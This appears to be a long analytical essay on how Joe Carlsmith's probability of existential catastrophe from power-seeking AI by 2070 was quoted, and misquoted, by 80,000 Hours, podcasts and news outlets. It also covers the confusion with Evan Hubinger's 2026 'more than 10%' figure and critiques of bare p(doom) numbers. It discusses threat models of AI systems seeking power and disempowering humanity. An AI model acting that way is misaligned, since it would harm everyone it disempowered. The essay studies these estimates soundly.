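In 2025 the charity replaced Hilton's article with one that concentrates on power-seeking, as Qureshi (2025) explained in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*. The newer article does give Carlsmith's figures. A 2026 version, 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, includes them in a list of evidence about how likely an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI is. It first gives the range of his reviewers' estimates for such a catastrophe by 2070, then adds that Carlsmith "estimated the risk was 5%" and "later adjusted this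 to above 10%".

"The risk" refers back to the event the reviewers were estimating, so anyone who copies only the part about Carlsmith leaves out the outcome, the cause and the date, which the full entry gives.

The entry omits the six credences and the reason for the increase. Further down, 80,000 Hours writes that powerful AI now seems closer than it did when researchers collected the survey estimates, and that this probably raises the risk. That may be right, but a reader could assume it also explains Carlsmith's increase, which he attributed mostly to the 5% having been too low from the start.

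80,000 Hours also divides the argument differently. It makes five claims:

- People will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals.
- Such systems may be inclined to seek power and aim to disempower humanity.
- They could succeed, and this would be an existential catastrophe.
- People might build them without enough safeguards.
- Work on the problem is neglected and tractable.

The last claim is a reason to choose a career in the field and has no counterpart among Carlsmith's premises. The claim about long-term goals covers roughly his first two premises. The claim about success combines his fifth and sixth, but is weaker than his fifth, which requires that AI systems actually disempower nearly everyone. 80,000 Hours puts no probability on any of the five claims, and readers would have to go to the report to see how Carlsmith got 5%.

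The charity's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. It says it is very uncertain and gives no estimate of its own in the passage on likelihood, but it considers even a 1% chance of something like human extinction worth taking very seriously. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% and his later one of more than 10% are both above that level.

The 80,000 Hours list includes a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Carlsmith's 2021 estimate was also 5%, but this is not evidence that the researchers agreed with him. The survey's wording did not limit the cause to power-seeking, and 80,000 Hours gives no deadline for the survey's figure.

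### Podcasts

The podcasts that include Carlsmith's figure are mostly readings of written work. Carlsmith's own feed has the most complete one, an audio version of the entire report. It includes all the premises and qualifications, but 27,000 words take about three hours to read aloud.

The podcast edition of the Alignment Newsletter is much shorter but loses little. Shah's summary, read aloud, keeps the date and the six claims. It also includes the couple of percentage points Carlsmith would add for other scenarios, which most later retellings omit.

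A podcast reading of Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* opens with a looser version of the 5% estimate. Soares agrees that there is "at least a 5% chance of catastrophic risk from AI by 2070", and describes this as Carlsmith's conclusion. He keeps the date but changes "existential" to "catastrophic", which could include disasters that humanity recovers from. Power-seeking is mentioned only in the title. "At least" also turns Carlsmith's estimate into a minimum, which is defensible because Carlsmith considered the product of his probabilities a lower bound. Soares then calls the number much too low, so listeners hear an objection to the 5% before they hear how Carlsmith arrived at it.

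On 16 April 2026, 80,000 Hours released a podcast episode narrating its article on power-seeking. If the narration included the article's list of estimates, more podcast listeners probably came across Carlsmith's figures there than anywhere else.

Carlsmith's interviews are less useful for tracing the estimates than one might expect. Greenberg (2021) interviewed him for *Utopia on earth and morality without guilt* less than four months after the report came out, but the episode description is about utopias and the demands of morality. Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris (2023) published *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* in the same month as the essay in which Carlsmith called his 5% too low. The topics they list include a drowning child, whether we live in a simulation, and decision theory.

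The Future of Life Institute's *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk* follows that essay more closely. The listed topics include abstract models versus gut feelings and whether claims of AI risk are falsifiable. The description contains no percentage, and neither does the Forethought research organisation's page for a more recent interview, which took place after Carlsmith moved to Anthropic. He may have given a number in any of these conversations, since the descriptions cover only part of what was said.

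Carlsmith came close to giving a p(doom) figure in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked whether a general audience should be "scared witless", and suggested that people could fear AI as they fear nuclear war without believing they are doomed. Carlsmith replied, "I'm not here to tell you 90% doom or anything like that." He then gave his basic reason for concern rather than a number, saying that people may create beings so much more powerful than themselves that humanity's position depends on what those beings choose to do.

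Carlsmith used the 90% figure to explain what he wasn't trying to persuade Patel's audience of, not as an estimate. Someone collecting p(doom) values might still treat it as an upper limit and combine it with his "more than 10%", but the resulting range of 10% to 90% would reveal very little about what he believes.

The table lists the uses of Carlsmith's figures in podcasts and by 80,000 Hours.

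| Use | Figure | Premises | 2070 | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Newsletter, podcast edition | 5%, plus a couple of points | All six claims | Yes | Yes |
| Soares's comments, read aloud | "At least" 5% | Not in the opening | Yes | In the title |
| Carlsmith's audio version of the report | About 5%, then more than 10% | All six, with credences | Yes | Yes |
| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | None from Carlsmith in the summary | Argument only | No | Yes |
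| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | 5%, then "above 10%" | Five different claims, without credences | In the sentence about his reviewers | In the same sentence |

Everyone in the table works in or near the field Carlsmith was writing for. Their versions mostly keep the date and the cause but tend to leave out the credences.

### Another person's number: Hubinger's "more than 10%"

A "more than 10%" estimate that made headlines in September 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, rather than from Carlsmith. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the first stage of training Anthropic's models, resigned from the company and warned that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger then wrote on X that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade, though he considered the risk from current models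 low.

The BBC, CBS News, Fox Business and Axios all ran stories. Ten months earlier, Carlsmith had published his "double-digit" figure shortly before joining Anthropic himself, but the news search found no coverage of it. The reasons are unknown, but Hubinger's claim may have drawn more attention because it had a near deadline, fitted in a sentence and followed a colleague's resignation. Carlsmith's figure had no date and appeared in one sentence of a long post about taking a job.

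Some outlets reported Hubinger's figure in full. The BBC's opening sentence, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), includes the words "greater than", the outcome and the time frame, the next decade. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also includes all three.

Other outlets omitted the deadline or changed it. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives no time frame. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) has only "soon" in its headline, although its description of the story mentions a decade. The text of The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but the line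 under the headline has "within the decade", which many readers will take to mean by about 2030.

Some coverage also changed the number. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, Maxwell (2026) reported the minimum as a flat 10%. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) of Axios opened with researchers acknowledging a "non-zero chance", which could mean any probability above zero.

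Maxwell was more careful than most about current risks. The summary under her headline includes Hubinger's view that they are low, which the headlines leave out. Without it, a reader may picture today's chatbots killing everyone, when Hubinger was worried about systems that don't exist yet. Scribner made a similar point by citing the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which found that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control.

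But Maxwell also attached a condition that the other accounts don't have, "without proper safeguards", which could change the estimate a great deal. If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that people will have proper safeguards, and that these would remove the danger, then a 10% chance of extinction without safeguards becomes a 5% chance overall.

McGreevy (2026), in the Fox Business article *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept the decade in the headline. The page's title, shown in the browser tab, is "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent". "Official" and "admits" make one employee's credence sound like a fact that the company had been hiding. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that most non-technical people assume a figure from someone in Hubinger's position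 is an expert estimate.

Under the label "Reality check", Scribner warned readers that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and that insiders use p(doom) as shorthand for their guesses. He also explained that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. These caveats are more helpful than a bare percentage, and they would also apply to Carlsmith's figures.

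For the odds themselves, Scribner linked to PauseAI's list and quoted several well-known people. Carlsmith is in neither place.

Scribner's article also includes a chart that is easy to misread. It appears under the heading "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" but shows experts' estimates of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030, which go up to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. 80,000 Hours cites what appears to be the same study and notes that the study's definition of catastrophic harm falls far short of extinction.

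The largest error was in Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, published on the small site Auton AI News. The headline attributes Hubinger's 10% to Coxon and changes the timeframe from ten years to 2030. Chen seems to have combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade". The summary at the top of the same article correctly attributes both the 10% and the ten years to Hubinger.

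### The two figures side by side

Carlsmith's figure would be even easier to confuse with Hubinger's, because the number is the same and they now work for the same company.

| | Carlsmith | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | More than 10% | More than 10% |
| Stated | May 2022 | September 2026 |
| Event | Existential catastrophe, which people might survive without power | Death of all humans |
| Deadline | 2070 | About September 2036 |
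| Cause | Power-seeking AI | AI |
| Conditions | None, so it allows for the chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070 | None in most accounts |
| Published reasoning | A long report, with six credences for the earlier 5% and none for this figure | A post on X |

A reader who merged the two estimates would be most wrong about timing. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance between 2022 and 2070 would mean only about 2% in any ten years, while 10% per decade from 2026 would add up to about 37% by 2070. Neither Carlsmith nor Hubinger is likely to think the risk is constant, but the calculation roughly shows how much more alarming Hubinger's claim is.

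If Hubinger had rogue, power-seeking systems in mind, anyone who accepts his figure must also accept Carlsmith's, because everyone dying by 2036 would be an existential catastrophe before 2070. But someone could accept Carlsmith's figure and reject Hubinger's. They could think it 15% likely that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 and still consider extinction by 2036 very unlikely, because they expect the dangerous systems to arrive later or expect people to survive them.

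Merging the figures could also create a false trend. Carlsmith estimated 5% in 2021 and more than 10% in 2022. If somebody else's 2026 estimate of more than 10% within a decade were attributed to him, he would appear to have become steadily more alarmed.

It may not show that Hubinger has become more alarmed either. In August 2022, a commenter on the forum post announcing Hilton's article wrote that Hubinger had recently given an estimate of about 80%. The comment is second-hand and doesn't define the event, which may well have been broader than extinction and had no deadline. The two estimates are compatible, since "more than 10%" is only a minimum and a catastrophe could come after 2036.

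The six premises in Carlsmith's report are all about what will happen by 2070, so a reader looking there for the reasoning behind Hubinger's number could not apply them directly to 2036. The reader would need a new credence for each premise, starting with whether APS systems will be feasible by then, and another step from humanity losing power to everyone dying.

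## What the bare number told readers and what it left out

People who quoted Carlsmith's estimate in a sentence, a title or a table row usually included the year 2070, while many p(doom) figures come with no date. The table compares these short versions with his own. A dash means the detail is missing from the line containing the number, and "nearby" means it appears elsewhere on the same page. The table leaves out summaries of the whole argument, such as Shah's.

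| Use | Point or floor | Event | Route | Date | Conditions | Range | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's report, 2021 | About 5%, point | Existential catastrophe | Misaligned power-seeking | 2070 | None, so it allows for APS systems not being feasible | About 1–10% | Six premises with credences |
| Carlsmith's note, 2022 | More than 10%, floor | Existential catastrophe | Power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | Only for the 5% | Only for the 5% |
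| Forum comment, 2021 | About 3%, point | "AI risk" | — | — | — | — | — |
| Soares's comments, opening | At least 5%, floor | "Catastrophic risk" | AI; power-seeking in the title | 2070 | — | — | Nearby |
| Course-project summary, opening | Roughly 5%, point; more than 10%, floor | Existential catastrophe | "Advanced AI" | 2070 | Nearby | — | Nearby |
| aimodels-fyi, title | More than 10%, floor | Existential catastrophe | Power-seeking | 2070 | Nearby | — | Nearby, without credences |
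| AI Impacts, table rows | 0.05, point; 0.1+, floor | Existential catastrophe | "Advanced, planning, strategic AI" | 2070 | Nearby | — | Nearby |
| Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar | 5%, point | Extinction, with his definition in a footnote | AI | Given | — | — | — |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | 5%, point; above 10%, floor | "The risk", explained nearby | Nearby | Nearby | — | — | — |
| Automated critique of the 2025 post | "Double-digit" | Extinction | — | — | — | — | — |

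None of the eight versions by other people repeats Carlsmith's range, and none gives the reasons for the number in the same line. Six give the date in that line or near it. Only the aimodels-fyi title gives power-seeking as the cause next to the number.

Changing the event an estimate refers to is more serious than leaving out its range, which makes the estimate look firmer than it was but doesn't change what is being estimated. *taboo p doom* gives the example of two people with the same p(doom), one of whom expects AI to strip humans for their atoms, while the other expects a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and people may live very good lives. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* described a worse misunderstanding, in which Alice says 90% and means disempowerment, while Bob says 5% and means extinction. Bob considers disempowerment 95% likely and is willing to accept it for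 the sake of building AI, but Alice hears his 5% and concludes that he expects people to stay in charge.

The short versions were more likely to make Carlsmith sound less worried than he was. Readers will underestimate his concern if they think the 5% covers later dates or other kinds of AI catastrophe, or that it is the risk once advanced AI exists. Those who have seen only the 5% also don't know that he raised it to more than 10% in 2022. Readers will overestimate his concern if they take the 5% as his probability of extinction or of a catastrophe within ten years, because he presumably put both below 5%.

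Readers who see only "5%" can't tell whose estimate it is, since 5% was also the researchers' median in the 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean answer to one of the survey's questions, about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", was 16.2%, so a minority of the 1,321 respondents must have given much higher numbers. The organisers of a Harvard event adapted the question for their audience, whose median answer was between 40% and 60%. They attributed the gap partly to who had chosen to attend and partly to changes in the wording.

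### Two readers who both say 5%

Even two readers who mean the same event can assign different credences to Carlsmith's six premises and reach the same overall probability for opposite reasons.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 100% | 10% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 95% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 15% | 80% |
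| 4. Major damage | 80% | 90% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 50% | 85% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 5.4% | 5.2% |

In a list of p(doom) values, both would appear at 5%. But A is certain the technology is coming and fairly confident developers can make it safe. B doubts it will arrive in time and thinks it would probably be disastrous if it did. The next table shows how each should respond to news, if the news changes nothing else they believe. It includes Carlsmith's 2021 credences for comparison.

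| What they learn | Reader A | Reader B | Carlsmith, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 5.4% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| APS systems will be feasible by 2070 | 5.4% | 52% | 7.9% |
| Alignment will be much harder, if anyone can build them | 36% | 6.5% | 13% |
| Both | 36% | 65% | 20% |

News about AI capabilities should multiply B's estimate by ten and leave A's unchanged. News that alignment is hard should multiply A's estimate by nearly seven and raise B's by only about a point. So A and B would also disagree about what to find out next and whether a demonstration of an impressive new system is a reason to worry.

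B's view is plausible. In the forum discussion of *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a commenter described people who think that current language models won't lead to human-level AI but that whatever does will be hard to align. Such people might give a low probability of doom before 2030 and a high one before 2100. Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Wallace and the anonymous software engineer, both gave 2% but differed in much the same way.

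The example also shows why readers shouldn't treat a 2021 figure as a view about late 2026. If B raised their probability for the first premise from 10% to 80% because of the considerable progress in AI since then, B's total would now be 42%, while A's would still be 5.4%. Someone who finds an old 5% beside a name can't tell whether that person reasoned like A or like B.

Carlsmith's case is easier because he published his credence for each premise, but he has since raised the overall estimate without updating them. Some also depend on when he wrote them. His 40% for the third premise allowed for fifty years of progress on alignment, and five of those years have passed. His credence in the fourth premise would be affected by how people have responded to any early failures since 2021. A reader who wants to use the argument today would need to assign new credences to all six premises.

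A single number also doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, you could reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. Lohn calls the lower figure "Belief" and the higher one "Plausibility", and the gap between them measures how much you don't know.

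Lohn divides an expert's opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which add up to 100%. The probability is the certainty that it will happen divided by the sum of the two certainties. Someone with 5% certainty for, 95% against and no ignorance gives a probability of 5%. So does someone with 0.1% for, 1.9% against and 98% ignorance. The first person has nearly ruled the catastrophe out, while the second has hardly any evidence either way.

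Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. This method still depends on numbers that experts would have to make up. When Lohn combines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, their joint Belief is 32% if the rest of each expert's opinion is ignorance, but about 3% or 4% if the rest is certainty that all will be well. Carlsmith had a simpler way to show how little he knew, a range of 1% to 10%, but every short version in the first table left it out.

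### The case against bare figures

King's complaint that the term is ambiguous applies far more to the retellings than to the report, which defines the event it assigns a probability to. *Stop talking about p(doom)* also discusses persuasion. King thinks most people find explicit probabilities strange, and that attaching one to an already strange claim makes people reject both the number and the claim. He suggests first getting people used to probabilities on harmless subjects, such as a 60% chance of going to a party. When discussing AI with a general audience, he would just call it risky and say we are gambling with our lives on an unproven technology.

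Carlsmith did something close to this in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, where he explained why powerful AI worried him without giving an estimate of his own. But most people who quoted his figures wrote for readers in or near the field, who were less likely than a general audience to object to the use of probabilities.

Gold worries that the public will believe the numbers too readily, which is nearly the opposite of King's worry. He was responding to Hubinger's September 2026 estimate, but his argument applies to estimates from anyone with a relevant job title. He contrasts these estimates with Covid forecasts by epidemiologists, who had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and biological mechanisms that others had tested. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities help people compare and update their beliefs, but he thinks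 that stating one in public implies evidence that doesn't exist. He would prefer that people explain what could go wrong without giving a number.

Carlsmith warned readers to hold his numbers lightly, but people who quoted them left the warning out. 80,000 Hours lists his 5% and "above 10%" alongside surveys of researchers as evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The list omits his arguments, which are the evidence he offered, so a reader could mistake the two numbers for findings.

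Another criticism is that people use p(doom) to show which side they are on. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the number works like "some sort of weird astrological sign". He also objects that people with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen, as A and B do, and that most people lack the training to express a meaningful probability. He would rather ask what minimum policy a person thinks would prevent extinction.

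Readers did treat Carlsmith's 5% as a sign of whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, though he published it to help people find where they disagreed. A forum commenter who contrasted him with safety researchers saw him as an optimist, while forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament may have seen him as a "doomer".

Commenters pointed out that Yudkowsky's question about policy leaves open who would enact the policy, and that policies change the probability of extinction without determining whether it happens. One of them thought it would be "crazy to never give bottom-line estimates" when discussing the risk of an AI takeover. Neel Nanda, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, has since declined to give an interviewer a p(doom). He said he wasn't very confident in his answer, and that asking people for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are.

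Yudkowsky also wants probabilities to be conditional on what people do. Carlsmith's 5% includes his expectation that people will take precautions, such as reacting to early failures. If governments and companies decided that 5% was low enough to stop taking precautions, the estimate would no longer apply.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raise the most general objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar enough to an AI catastrophe has happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable model, which astronomers can do for asteroid impacts but nobody can do for AI. The third is to ask people to trust the forecaster's judgement. On the first method, the blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons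 that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to current technology.

A good track record would normally help with that, but Narayanan and Kapoor show why it helps little with very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of the other forecaster getting the better score. A few hundred forecasts of similar events could reveal the difference between 5% and 10%, but AI catastrophes have no similar events to forecast.

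They want forecasters to explain their process and evidence clearly, and Carlsmith did this better than almost anyone else who has given a p(doom). But while his arguments about alignment could persuade a reader that the third premise is uncertain, they don't show why it should get 40% rather than 30% or 50%, which would make the total 3.9% or 6.4%. He hardly argued for the first premise at all. By this standard, the report justifies taking the danger seriously but doesn't justify the 5% figure.

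Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on such estimates and should choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. A commenter asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. That is a fair question if the probability is unknown, since ignorance is no more a reason to assume 0.01% than 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer it in a footnote, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. People can accept that view of what governments may do without thinking that the risk is low.

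### Percentages and odds

How someone asks for an extinction estimate can affect the answer more than anything in the argument. The tournament's organisers surveyed the public about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 5% when they asked for a percentage, but less than one in ten million when they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* called this strong evidence of anchoring, the tendency of people's answers to drift towards numbers they have just seen. A person who thinks in percentages may treat 1% as the smallest sensible answer.

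The organisers changed two things at once, so the result doesn't show whether the odds or the examples had more effect. One suggestion was to test them separately by showing some people percentages with rare examples, such as the 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and showing others odds with common examples, such as rolling a five.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If using odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of a thousand and the experts' by ten thousand, the employee would be right, but the published medians would still be badly misleading. Nobody in the discussion knew of an experiment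 that had tested this on experts.

Carlsmith's 5% is less likely than an off-the-cuff answer to be a product of answering in percentages, because he got it by multiplying six moderate probabilities. Anyone who gives every premise at least 10% can't end up below one in a million, and his lowest credence was 40%. It is hard to believe that he would have called a 40% chance one in a thousand if Open Philanthropy had preferred odds. Percentages also didn't prevent a very low total, since Thorstad's came to one in five million. But a reader who sees only the total, without the premises, can't tell it from a guess by somebody who thought 5% sounded suitably small.

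### The case for giving a number

Carlsmith defended using numbers by arguing that words are worse, and he cited Ord's discussion in *The Precipice* of the drawbacks of leaving risks vague. The retellings support this argument, since SummaryBot's "nontrivial" and the "non-zero chance" in Axios are compatible with almost any estimate, including ones too low for any reasonable person to act on.

Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor count this against using numbers, because they think it shows that people interpret the same number very differently. But the number also made that difference visible. Had Khan said only that she was optimistic, her listeners would probably have imagined a much lower estimate and would not have been bewildered.

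A number also gives critics something to dispute. Bensinger needed only Carlsmith's total to start an argument about overconfidence. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking people for their p(doom) as a way to start a discussion. With employees of AI companies, it suggests explaining the arguments to those who say less than 1%, and discussing with those who say 80% what someone in their position should do. It describes the number as much less useful between two people who already know the basics.

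Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% were far enough apart to show that they disagreed, and they then used the report's premises to find out why. Matching numbers are less informative, since two people who both say 5% might never discover that they disagree about alignment. Carlsmith also needed more than the total to correct his own estimate, since he relied on the 65% he had written down for the first premise.

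For some decisions, however, a rough total is enough. *Cutting AI Safety down to size*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe is already enough reason to try to pause AI development, and that differences above that level generally don't change what people should do. Someone who agrees can act on either of Carlsmith's figures without knowing the credences behind it, but would still need to check that he was estimating the kind of event they had in mind.

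Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that even a correct average can mislead. When people are very unsure of each step in an argument, a few pessimistic possibilities can account for most of the average risk. His own best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and he prefers to summarize his findings by saying that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

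Reader B's 5.2% combines a 10% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, in which case the risk is 52%, with a 90% chance that they won't be, in which case there is no risk from this argument. B can use the 5.2% to decide how much to spend on safety before finding out whether the systems will be feasible. But B also has a good reason to pay for early warning of APS systems, and to prepare measures that governments could adopt quickly if the warning came. Reader A is already certain that the systems will be feasible, so early warning of that wouldn't help A.
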